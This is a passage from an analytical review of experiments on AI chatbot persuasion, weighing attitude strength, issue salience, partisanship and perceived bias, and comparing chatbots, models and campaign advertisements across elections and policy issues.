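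The conversations had no detectable effect on attitudes to legalizing cannabis, which they did not target. People seem to have changed their minds about the measure without changing their views on drugs more generally. Luker's research on abortion activists suggests that attitudes are harder to change when they are connected to other beliefs. If so, those connections may have been weak for psychedelics. But attitudes to cannabis may have moved by a few points, which the sample was too small to detect.

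### Arguments against people's most important positions

A better test would start with attitudes people say are important to them. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) asked Americans to name a political issue they cared deeply about and give their position on it. The language model GPT-3 turned each answer into a statement the participant could rate, then wrote arguments for and against it. Participants read these arguments but did not talk with a chatbot. In the first three of the five experiments, the answers covered 66 topics, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of the answers.

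The second of these experiments comes closest to comparing strong and weak attitudes directly, because each participant considered both the core issue they had named and a peripheral issue, chosen from a list of ten, that they followed but had no strong opinion about. Average certainty was 96 out of 100 for core issues and 65 for peripheral ones. A week later, 81% of participants gave the same rating on their core issue, compared with 44% on the peripheral one.

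Participants read four supportive arguments, four opposing ones or two of each. Velez and Liu asked some participants to set their feelings aside and focus on the truth of each argument. They told others not to worry about accuracy and to think about what the argument meant to them, given their existing beliefs. The table shows how much lower people's certainty was than that of participants who read only supportive arguments, in points on a nine-point scale, with standard errors in brackets.

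| Instructions | Arguments | Core issue | Peripheral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on truth | Opposing only | −0.17 (0.07) | −0.52 (0.15) |
| Focus on truth | Both sides | −0.18 (0.07) | −0.39 (0.14) |
| Focus on existing beliefs | Opposing only | −0.13 (0.07) | −0.02 (0.15) |
| Focus on existing beliefs | Both sides | −0.05 (0.07) | −0.10 (0.15) |

When people focused on the truth, opposing arguments reduced their certainty roughly three times as much on peripheral issues as on core ones. Their agreement with their own position also fell on peripheral issues, by 0.22 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, although the smaller of these changes could be due to chance. Agreement did not detectably change on core issues. These results fit the view that strong attitudes resist persuasion. But when people focused on their existing beliefs, core and peripheral issues showed no clear difference.

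The threefold difference also arises partly because answers about core issues varied less to begin with. Before the experiment, certainty about these issues averaged 8.4 out of 9, with a standard deviation less than half that for peripheral issues. Measured in standard deviations, certainty fell by 0.19 for core issues and 0.27 for peripheral ones, which is a much smaller difference.

This experiment doesn't hold the issue fixed either, because a participant's core and peripheral issues differed in more than their importance. Gun control was one of the ten peripheral issues and also one of the core issues people named most often. Comparing people who cared deeply about gun control with people who merely followed it would separate the effect of attitude strength from that of the issue, though the groups would be small.

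Participants judged opposing arguments less fairly on core issues than on peripheral ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated supportive arguments 2.7 points stronger than opposing ones on core issues, compared with about 0.5 points on peripheral issues. They also made more dismissive comments when an argument challenged a core position. Taber and Lodge would have expected this, but they would also have expected attitudes to harden, which did not happen.

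### Longer and more hostile arguments

A single sentence may be too weak to move a strong attitude in either direction. In their third experiment, Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people and showed them either an unrelated text or a paragraph that passionately rebutted their core position. The rebuttal reduced agreement with that position by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale (standard error 0.09), equivalent to 8.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People's certainty, measured with several questions, did not change.

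A written argument moved people by 8.5 points in the core-issue experiment, which is more than one would expect if people hardly ever moved on the issues they cared about most. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 200-word messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinion on ordinary policies by 6.1 and 6.9 points. Those averages include people who already agreed, whereas everyone in the core-issue experiment read an argument against their own view. Conversations moved opponents 1.6 times as far as the average participant. If written messages did the same, the comparable figures would be about 10 and 11 points. This comparison is rough because the countries, models and questions differed.

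The most politically knowledgeable third of participants moved 0.43 points further than the least knowledgeable third. Taber and Lodge's work would predict the opposite, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and was barely significant (P = 0.048).

Velez and Liu then made the arguments hostile. Supporters of free public college, for example, read that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". Most people had scored at or near the top of the earlier scales, which left little room for their scores to rise if their attitudes hardened. The researchers therefore measured how willing people were to defend their position in public and to make sacrifices for it. The table gives the effects in scale points, relative to a group that read an unrelated text, with standard errors in brackets.

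| Experiment and argument | Willingness to defend the position | Willingness to bear costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2,017 people), hostile | +0.19 (0.07) | +0.18 (0.06) |
| Fifth (1,922 people), hostile | −0.02 (0.09) | +0.20 (0.07) |
| Fifth (1,922 people), civil | −0.22 (0.09) | +0.09 (0.07) |

Three of the four results for hostile arguments show backlash. The civil argument made people less willing to defend their position and had no clear effect on their willingness to make sacrifices for it. Backlash against AI-written arguments is possible on issues that matter to people, but it seems to depend on tone. These scales measure commitment more than opinion, so an insulted person may become more willing to defend a position without agreeing with it more strongly. Campaigns trying to change minds would have little reason to use hostile arguments.

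### Conspiracy theories that people already believed

Conspiracy beliefs are another hard case. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief also fell among people for whom it was entrenched and important to their identity.

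This is strong evidence that committed people can be moved, but it doesn't show that they move as far as everyone else, because the effect could still be smaller among them. The comparison also depends on the units. If everyone's belief falls by a fifth, firm believers move more in points but the same amount in percentage terms.

Conspiracy theories also differ from most political issues because they make claims about what happened. A chatbot can explain why evidence for a secret plot is wrong, but it can't refute the view that abortion is immoral in the same way. People may give up an important factual belief but keep an equally important moral one.

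### Politically involved people

In an exploratory analysis, Lin and colleagues found that politically involved people moved less. Involvement is closer to attitude strength than scale position is, because people who follow politics probably care more about political questions and have thought about them longer. But they have probably also heard more of the arguments, so the result fits the information view just as well.

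Exploratory findings like this need to be replicated. Lin and colleagues recorded 12 characteristics of participants before the conversations in each of their three election experiments, and a search through that many will often turn up a difference by chance. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the larger effect on politically knowledgeable people in *Confronting Core Issues*, because involvement and knowledge, though different, usually go together.

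A ceiling effect can also make involved people look resistant. In the American election experiment, chatbots encouraged some participants to vote for a candidate they already supported. Compared with a chatbot that argued for the other side, this raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4 to 5 points among people who were not certain to vote. Among those who already answered 100%, the difference was less than 1 point. Lin and colleagues think the ceiling is the likely reason. A ceiling on the likelihood of voting can't explain why involved people might change their preferred candidate less, unless their preferences were also close to the end of the scale the chatbot was arguing for.

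### How the three views compare

There is some evidence that people with stronger attitudes move less. Certainty fell less on core issues than on peripheral ones under one set of instructions, and politically involved people moved less. Velez and Liu also cite older studies in which important attitudes were harder to change and corrections worked less well on misperceptions that people considered important. None of these results suggests that strong attitudes are nearly immovable. Evidence that people defend strong attitudes by moving the other way is limited to hostile arguments.

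The results fit Coppock's view well on the direction of attitude change but less well on its size. In almost every comparison, people moved towards a civil argument or did not detectably move. The difference between 15.2 points for opponents and 9.4 for everyone might disappear if effects were measured as a share of the room people had to move. But strong supporters and strong opponents of the psychedelics measure had similar room to move, and one group moved nearly three times as far as the other.

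Using personal information to tailor chatbots' arguments added less than half a point to their effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues see as further support for the idea that people respond alike. Tailoring works only if different people respond to different arguments, so this is good evidence that the same arguments tend to work best for most people. It is weaker evidence about how far each person moves. If every argument moved people with weak attitudes by 12 points and people with strong attitudes by 4, choosing a different argument for each group would gain nothing, even though the effect would be two thirds smaller for people with strong attitudes.

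The information view explains the larger effects among initial opponents better than it explains the results on core issues. Three quarters of participants in the second experiment had held their core position for more than four years, and most had discussed the issue in the previous six months. These participants had presumably heard the main arguments against their view. If commitment and familiarity both reduce persuasion, a written rebuttal should have had very little effect, yet it moved people by 8.5 points. The rebuttal may have included something new to them, but Velez and Liu did not measure this.

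### The missing measurement

None of these experiments shows how far people move on the same issue when they start with the same opinion but differ in how certain they are of it and how important the issue is to them. Extremity could not explain a difference in how far such people move, because they have the same room to move and disagree with the chatbot by the same amount.

Hackenburg and colleagues already have most of the data for this comparison. They asked people how confident they were in their initial opinion and how important the issue was to them, and gave some of their systems these answers to help tailor arguments. But the analyses they list do not test whether confident people, or people who found the issue important, moved less.

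They have too few responses on any single issue to make this comparison, but they could make it within each issue and then average the results. Their two later studies contain 47,417 responses. If one in twenty came from the control group, and the standard deviation of opinion change was 16 points after persuasion and 10 in the control group, the difference in persuasion between the more and less certain halves would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Matching people by their starting opinion would make the estimate somewhat less precise, but a difference of 2 points should still be easy to detect.

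The same data would be less useful for separating the strength of people's attitudes from how much they already know. The political knowledge test asked only how many members the UK Parliament has and how often voters elect them. Someone can answer both correctly and know nothing about the policy under discussion. Researchers would also need to ask participants which arguments they already knew.

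## Whether salient and partisan issues show smaller effects

Elections and long-running political disputes attract attention and divide people by party. If either salience or partisanship makes people harder to persuade, chatbots should have smaller effects on these topics than on less salient, less partisan issues. The American presidential race seems to fit this prediction, but chatbots shifted voters more than three times as much in two other national elections.

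### Three national elections

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The table compares people whose chatbots argued for opposite candidates. The last column is the difference in the share who would vote for each candidate if the election were held that day.

| Election | Participants | Candidate preference (0 to 100 scale) | Intention to vote for each candidate (pp) |
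|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

If 2.9 points separate the two American groups, each chatbot moved preferences by only about 1.5 points, and the Canadian effect was more than three times as large. Vargiu and Nai describe the American result as a rise of about 2 to 3 points in support for the chatbot's candidate, which makes it sound like a one-sided effect and makes the Canadian effect seem only twice as large. The gap in voting intentions was similar. From before the conversation to after it, the share intending to vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points in the United States and by 5.0 to 7.2 in Canada.

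The American effect may have been small because voters had already heard a great deal about Donald Trump, who had been president for four years and was the Republican nominee for the third election in a row. If so, US presidential elections are unusual and a poor guide to elections elsewhere.

It should then be easier to argue for a less familiar candidate. Chatbots raised the intention to vote for Harris, who was less familiar, slightly more than for Trump (2.1 points compared with 1.4), but the difference is barely larger than its standard error. In Canada, Mark Carney had only just entered electoral politics, while Pierre Poilievre had been in Parliament for two decades, yet chatbots did at least as well when arguing for Poilievre. Neither comparison is a strong test, because a chatbot can help a familiar candidate by criticizing an unfamiliar opponent.

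The three experiments differed in other ways. The Canadian and Polish ones took place months later and used a different set of language models. Some American conversations focused on the candidates' policies and others on their personalities, whereas Lin and colleagues varied the chatbots' persuasion strategies in the other two countries. American presidential elections are also effectively a choice between two parties, while Canada has several sizeable parties and Poland holds a first round with many candidates. In those two countries, a supporter of a smaller party could move from one leading candidate towards the other without abandoning their own party.

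The strength of voters' starting opinions may also matter. Suppose that in both Canada and the United States, opposing chatbots leave committed voters 2 points apart and uncommitted voters 20 points apart. To match the measured results, 44% of Canadian participants would have to be uncommitted, compared with only 5% of American participants. Differences in commitment could therefore produce the whole gap between the two countries' results, but on these invented numbers they would have to be very large.

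The turnout results give no sign that Americans were generally less responsive to the chatbots than Canadians or Poles. Among both Harris and Trump supporters, a chatbot that argued for the participant's own candidate raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points compared with one that argued for the other side. In Canada the equivalent effects were 0.5 and 1.6 points, and neither was statistically significant. In Poland the effect was 4.4 points among Trzaskowski's supporters and a nonsignificant −2.0 among Nawrocki's. A ceiling on stated likelihood probably limited most of these effects.

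### Debates on thirty topics

Participants in one country's election experiment may differ in many ways from participants in another's. Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting one group of people and randomly assigning them to issues. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, using 900 Americans and topics of low, medium and high opinion strength.

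They started with 60 propositions from debating websites and similar sources, choosing ones that most people could argue about without research. About 20 workers on Mechanical Turk rated each proposition from 1 to 5 for how much they agreed with it, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. The strength of a topic was the average distance of its agreement ratings from the neutral answer, 3:

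strength = average of |agreement rating − 3|

If half the raters answered 4 and the other half answered 1, the topic's strength would be 1.5. Salvi and colleagues removed the ten topics on which raters agreed most with one another, then the 20 they found hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 by strength and divided them into three groups of ten.

Participants in the experiment debated either another person or GPT-4, on a topic from one of the three strength groups. Their opponent either had or did not have their age, gender, politics and other personal details. Each of the 12 combinations had 50 debates. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition, argued for a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared how much participants agreed with their opponent's side afterwards, using debates against a person who had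 no personal details about them as the baseline.

Across all topics, debating GPT-4 with access to personal details raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81% compared with debating a human (95% confidence interval 26 to 161%). The effect was also strong for topics on which people held weak or moderate prior opinions. For topics with strong prior opinions, the estimated increase was 64%, with an interval from −15 to 216% (P = 0.14). GPT-4 without personal details did not differ detectably from human opponents at any level of opinion strength.

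Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, reads this as support for the idea that people with strong views are harder to sway. The numbers don't justify that. Each group contained only a third of the debates, and the interval is so wide that any increase below about 92% would not have been significant, including the overall effect of 81%. If the three groups contributed about equally to the overall result, the low and medium groups averaged about 90%, and the difference between that and the 64% for high-strength topics is only about a third of its standard error. High-strength topics might reduce the effect a lot, a little or not at all.

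The conclusion also depends on the analysis. Salvi and colleagues originally planned to compare human opponents, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with personal details, leaving out humans with personal details. In that analysis, GPT-4 with personal details had a significant effect in all three topic groups.

A larger problem is that the measure of strength takes no account of how important a topic is to people, or of whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about it. Salvi and colleagues describe strength as reflecting how controversial or polarized a topic is, but their formula measures how extreme raters' opinions are. The low-strength group included the legality of abortion and the death penalty, alongside whether to keep the penny, while the high-strength group included school uniforms. Abortion had a strength of 0.94, based on 16 raters, and school uniforms 1.15, based on 20, so the gap is only about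 as large as its standard error.

In the experiment itself, a topic's group correlated very poorly with how extreme participants' first answers were, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version based on 820 participants. Random assignment made the people in the three groups alike on average, but it could not make the topics differ in the way the groups' names suggest.

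The earlier version also examined whether people changed their answer in either direction. Strength group made little difference, but knowledge seemed to matter. For each extra point in the average knowledge that Mechanical Turk workers reported about a topic, the odds of a changed answer fell by 73% (interval 35 to 89%). Average knowledge ranged only from about 3.4, for whether felons should regain the vote, to 4.25, for abortion, so the odds would fall by about two thirds across the whole range. Abortion, the topic workers reported knowing most about, was a low-strength topic by another measure.

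This result is the closest the experiment comes to a finding about salience, because people usually know more about issues that receive a lot of attention. It fits the view that new information drives persuasion. But participants who changed their answers were not necessarily persuaded, since they may have moved away from their opponent's position. People may also give steadier answers about familiar topics, whatever anyone says to them. How much participants had personally thought about their topic was more weakly related to change, and that relationship could be due to chance.

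The debate format also makes the results harder to apply to ordinary chatbot conversations, because participants had to argue for a side themselves. After debates between two people, participants' opinions had moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side on the five-point scale. After debates in which GPT-4 had personal details about them, their opinions had moved 0.14 points toward its side. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore be that it stopped people from persuading themselves. This effect could be different on a topic they had already argued about many times.

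Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later withdrew their claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them, in *Author Correction*. The corrected P value is 0.07 instead of 0.04. The full experiment may have been too small to settle that comparison, and each of its three topic groups was smaller than the full experiment.

### Immigration, schools and Ukraine

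Other researchers have chosen issues because they are divisive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their personal political views into the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial view. It wrote a single message, either generic or tailored to the person, or held a six-turn conversation. In some conversations it presented arguments directly, and in others it used motivational interviewing, asking questions that encourage people to find their own reasons to change.

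Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups, except that motivational interviewing on immigration had no clear effect. Conversations were no more persuasive than single messages, and tailoring added little. Liberals tend to have stronger moral convictions and less flexible views on immigration than conservatives, and Argyle and colleagues chose schools as their other issue partly because they expected the reverse pattern there. The effects were nevertheless similar on both issues.

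These effects are small next to the 15.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who initially disagreed with a British policy. The divisiveness of immigration and schools in the United States does not seem to explain the gap. When Chen and colleagues' chatbots argued against people's views on college tuition for illegal immigrants, opinions moved by the equivalent of about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Immigration was salient and partisan in both experiments, yet the effect Chen and colleagues found was at least three times as large.

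Chen and colleagues used newer models and asked about a specific policy, while Argyle and colleagues combined three questions about immigration. Someone can accept an argument about tuition without changing their general view of immigration. Whatever the reason, effects on the same well-known issue can differ between experiments by as much as effects differed between the American and Canadian elections. A small effect on one divisive issue is therefore weak evidence that divisiveness made the effect small.

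Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, gave a chatbot the easier task of moving people towards a middle position. In an experiment on American support for Ukraine with 811 participants, people chose a position on a seven-point scale, from ending all support to doing whatever it took to help Ukraine win. Walter excluded those who chose the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level. Everyone else then had a six-minute conversation with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to move them towards it.

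Polarization fell by about 20 percentage points compared with a control group, and the effect was still statistically significant a month later. The chatbot was equally effective with liberals and conservatives, which fits Coppock's view that people on both sides respond alike. However, Walter measured polarization as distance from the middle answer. If 20 points means a fifth of the greatest possible distance, it is 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, or 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot also asked people to become more moderate rather than join the other side, which may meet less partisan resistance.

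Members of the control group talked about Ukraine with a chatbot instructed to make them feel validated and more confident in their view. If this made some of them more extreme, the persuasive chatbot moved people by less than the 20-point difference between the groups.

Walter's other experiment, with 838 participants, was on whether to reduce immigration to the United States. Polarization fell by about 10 points after a conversation with AI, and by similar amounts after one with a paid human persuader or after reading a list of arguments. The effect on Ukraine was about twice as large, but this doesn't show that opinions on immigration are firmer, because the immigration figure measures change from people's own earlier answers and the Ukraine figure does not. Walter again excluded anyone who started in the middle, so some of the fall is probably drift rather than persuasion.

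### When people think the chatbot takes sides

An issue can divide the parties even when the person or machine discussing it seems neutral. Most experiments use a chatbot that seems neutral. Argyle and colleagues, for example, designed GPT-4's messages to avoid saying which groups supported each position. But Republicans have accused AI companies of building "woke" chatbots, and Democrats have raised concerns about other biases, so people may come to see a chatbot as on the other side.

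In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Each participant then had a three-round conversation about a claim they believed with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view.

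Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources that sided with the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning also showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party (Nancy Pelosi for Republicans, Donald Trump for Democrats). A control group saw no message, and another group read that AI companies try to correct biases, with no mention of which way they lean.

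| Before the conversation | Change in agreement with the claim (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No message | −1.20 |
| Weaker warning of bias against own party | −0.93 |
| Strongest warning of bias against own party | −0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%) and the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. The true reduction in persuasion may be larger. All participants started out agreeing with the claim at least moderately, so some of the change in every group was probably drift that would have happened without persuasion. If that drift was 0.3 points, the warning reduced the chatbot's effect from 0.90 to 0.56 points, or by 38%.

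People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, as Taber and Lodge would expect of people defending their side. They still moved a long way towards the position of a chatbot they had reason to think was biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant differences in the warning's effect between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong partisans and others. The effect also persisted whether or not the claim matched the position of the participant's party.

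The experiment randomly assigned who saw the warning, so it shows that partisanship attached to a source can reduce persuasion, but not that partisanship attached to an issue does. The warning's effect seemed strong on four of the six economic claims and close to zero on the other two, but these differences were not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because participants discussed only claims they believed, and people who believed different claims may have differed in other ways.

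In the election experiments, some of the resistance to the chatbots may be resistance to the source. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and a chatbot that argues for Trump makes its side obvious. But the chatbots in Canada and Poland took sides just as openly. Even if seeming partisan had weakened only the American chatbots, a 28% reduction would lower the Canadian effect from 10.0 points to 7.2, still far above the American 2.9.

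### Telling salience and polarization apart

The presidential race received more attention than the Massachusetts measure on psychedelics and divided voters more sharply by party, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of attention from that of partisanship.

The evidence suggests that how much attention an issue is currently getting matters less than what people already know about it. Chatbots moved Canadians and Poles much further than Americans, even though Canada and Poland were in the middle of national campaigns. In the debates, people changed their answers less on topics that raters knew more about. A chatbot may have little to add on an issue people have heard about for years, even if it is not currently in the news. But an issue can dominate the news for a month and still be new to most people. Both results are correlations, though, and familiar topics differ from unfamiliar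 ones in other ways.

The evidence on polarization is weaker still. Immigration, schools and the minimum wage all divide Americans by party, so experiments that compare them can't show what would happen on an equally well-known issue without a partisan divide. The strength groups in the debates did not measure partisan division. The warning about ChatGPT did isolate the effect of partisanship, but only by changing how people saw the chatbot.

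Canvassing in Ohio stopped working in the final weeks of the 2016 campaign. This is the closest thing to a test of salience alone, though partisan feeling may also have hardened by then. Lin and colleagues did not repeat their conversations at different stages of a campaign, so their results can't show whether the same chatbot would have persuaded American voters more a year earlier.

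## Whether the issue changes comparisons between persuaders

Developers and researchers often want to know whether a chatbot persuades better than a person, or which company's model persuades best. For these comparisons, the ranking matters more than the size of the effect on any one issue. If a difficult issue weakened every persuader in the same proportion, a test on any issue would give the right ranking.

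Suppose an advertisement moves opinion by 4 points on an easy issue and a chatbot moves it by 8. On an issue that halves both effects, they would move it by 2 and 4 points. The chatbot would still be twice as persuasive, but its lead would shrink from 4 points to 2. If its lead stayed at 4 points instead, the effects would be 2 and 6 points, and the chatbot would be three times as persuasive. When the advertisement's effect differs between issues, the chatbot's lead and the ratio of the two effects can't both stay the same, so a claim that AI has a "similar" advantage on two issues has to specify whether the lead or the ratio is similar.

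### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models. The first, in August 2025, compared four of the models with human persuaders. On immigration, some participants watched a 43-second video in which a person argued for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Others talked for up to 500 seconds with a chatbot that argued for the same policy. A control group watched an unrelated video.

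The researchers planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They therefore took the advertisement's effect from their earlier experiment, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, and reweighted it. They counted some of the earlier participants more heavily than others so that the group resembled the new one in age, politics and other respects. The table shows effects on the yes-or-no outcome, in percentage points.

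| Issue | Chatbots | Advertisement | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 20.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Minimum wage, reweighted advertisement | 13.6 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Minimum wage, original advertisement | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

The chatbots did better on both issues. Their lead in points is similar on the two issues only with the reweighted figure, while the ratio is similar only with the original figure. The comparison between issues therefore depends on whether a statistical adjustment is applied to the result for an advertisement that nobody in the new experiment saw.

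That reweighting removed about two fifths of the advertisement's effect, even though Chen and colleagues describe the differences between the two samples as small (57% of one and 62% of the other were women, for example). It also halved the standard error, from 1.6 points to 0.8, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise.

### The earlier experiments that found a draw

The minimum wage figure comes from a March 2025 experiment with 5,267 participants and an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiment covered three issues, each with its own advertisement. The differences in the last column come from a separate calculation, so they don't exactly match what you get by subtracting one of the other two columns from the other.

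| Issue | Chatbot (pp) | Advertisement (pp) | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | +2.6 (1.7) |
| Immigration | 20.3 | 19.1 | +1.4 (2.0) |
| Transgender people's use of restrooms | 6.0 | 9.8 | −3.6 (1.6) |

Averaged over the three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements had nearly identical effects. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* concludes that people and AI had similar effects whatever the issue, but its figures suggest that the comparison depended on the issue. Relative to the advertisement, the chatbot did 6.2 points worse on transgender rights than on the minimum wage, a difference 2.7 times its standard error. The pattern is the same on the full five-point scale.

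The difference may come from the advertisements rather than the issues. Each issue had only one advertisement, and the one on transgender rights was the longest, at 60 seconds compared with 30 and 43. It may also have been a good advertisement. Researchers would need to test several advertisements per issue to separate the effect of the issue from that of the advertisement.

An experiment in December 2024 had also found nearly equal effects, in this case for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher talking about undocumented students. The chatbot raised support for cheaper tuition by 15.5 points and the video by 15.7. Five weeks later, the effects were 6.9 and 7.0 points. The video was a demanding benchmark because the researchers had picked it for working well in earlier research.

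On immigration, the chatbots' effect on the yes-or-no outcome was 20.3 points in both March and August 2025, while the effect of the same 43-second advertisement fell from 19.1 points to 13.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models have overtaken campaign advertisements, but on this measure AI's lead grew only because the advertisement did worse. On the five-point scale, about half of the change in the gap came from the chatbots, whose effect rose from 0.48 to 0.57 points, and half from the advertisement, whose effect fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

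The chatbots differed in their instructions and the length of their writing, as well as in their models. In March, the chatbot had detailed instructions to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and typically wrote 281 words. The August chatbots had simpler instructions and typically wrote 614 words.

The advertisement's fall of 5.6 points is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it, though not easily. The fall also shows the risk of borrowing benchmarks, because it occurred within five months even though the video, question and recruitment website were the same. If the researchers had used the immigration figure from March without reweighting, AI's lead on that issue would have been 1.2 points instead of 6.8.

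A campaign would also care about cost, since showing someone a video is much easier than getting them into a conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates, based on effects on immigration attitudes, that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with advertisements. If the lasting effects on transgender rights attitudes were smaller than those on immigration by the same proportion as the immediate effects, the costs would be about $160 to $250 with a chatbot and $195 with advertisements, and the chatbot would no longer be clearly cheaper.

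Both versions rest on the assumption that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its effect outside a survey while a chatbot keeps all of it. The median expert the researchers consulted expected an advertisement to keep 14%, which would cut its cost per voter from $100 to about $7.

Other comparisons between AI and people also disagree. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared the two directly and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. About 76% of the variation in results was due to differences between the studies rather than chance, so AI and people may differ in persuasiveness in some settings even though the average difference is close to zero. The issue may explain some of this variation, but so may the models, the human persuaders and the format.

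### Whether the same model comes first on every issue

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in November 2025, tested four models on both sides of both issues. The table gives the percentage points by which each model moved people across the yes-or-no cutoff towards the side it argued for.

| Model | For cheaper tuition | Against cheaper tuition | For a higher minimum wage | Against a higher minimum wage |
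|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 |

Grok came last in all four columns, both here and on the five-point scale. If the models had been equally persuasive, the chance of the same one finishing last in all four columns would have been 1 in 64. Claude's lead is less secure because it came first in three columns here but in only two on the five-point scale, where it was third at arguing for a higher minimum wage.

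The August experiment gave a similar order with slightly older models. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both issues. Grok 4 came last on both when measured on the five-point scale, but GPT-4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on the minimum wage when measured by the yes-or-no outcome. Chen and colleagues infer that a model's persuasive ability carries over across issues. Their results support this for the weakest model, but they cover only two issues, both well-known American disputes.

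The models' ranking holds only when they argue the same case. Grok moved 19.1% of opponents towards cheaper tuition, while Claude moved 7.1% of supporters against it. If separate studies had run these two tests, a reader comparing them would have concluded that Grok was far more persuasive.

The instructions changed the ranking more than the issue did. These are the average effects over all four tasks, in percentage points:

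| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Instructing the models to use information moved GPT-5 from first place to last in average effect across the four tasks. These averages are imprecise because effects varied so much between tasks, but GPT-5 also fell behind Grok when the models argued for cheaper tuition. On that task, the instruction reduced GPT-5's effect from 25.9 points to 19.1 and raised Grok's from 15.8 to 22.8. A developer who tested its model with only one set of instructions could easily misjudge how it compares with its rivals, even if it chose the right issue.

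Hackenburg and colleagues made the opposite trade-off, testing 19 models across a politically balanced set of 707 issues. Their comparisons between models therefore don't depend on the peculiarities of two issues. But they had too few responses per issue to tell whether the best model on one issue was also the best on another.

### Benchmarks from a different contest

Comparisons are most misleading when the AI effect comes from one kind of issue and the human effect from another. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion on a little-known policy by 10 points, while advertisements in presidential races move opinion by about 1 point. The chatbot seems ten times as persuasive, but an advertisement about the same policy might have moved opinion by 7 points.

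This error can be large even on a familiar issue like immigration. In August 2025, the chatbots moved opinion on tuition by the equivalent of 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the immigration advertisement moved opinion on the same issue by 10. The average presidential advertisement that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved opinion of a candidate by 1.2 points. The chatbots look about 12 times as persuasive as advertising when compared with the presidential average, but they were only 1.4 times as persuasive as an advertisement on the same issue.

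The same caution applies to the experiment on legalizing psychedelics. Scientific American reports that this group of about 500 people had the largest shift in opinion. But Kalla and Broockman found that conventional campaigns also do better on ballot measures than in general elections. A fair benchmark would be a conventional campaign on the same measure.

For the US election, Lin and colleagues avoided this mismatch by comparing their chatbots with advertisements from other presidential races. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the chatbot that argued for Harris on policy grounds moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections.

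The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller advantage over advertisements. Waldron reports that it moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points, while Science in Poland quotes Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, as saying 2.3. If an advertisement moves voters by 1 point, the chatbot's effect was about 1.5 to 2.3 times as large.

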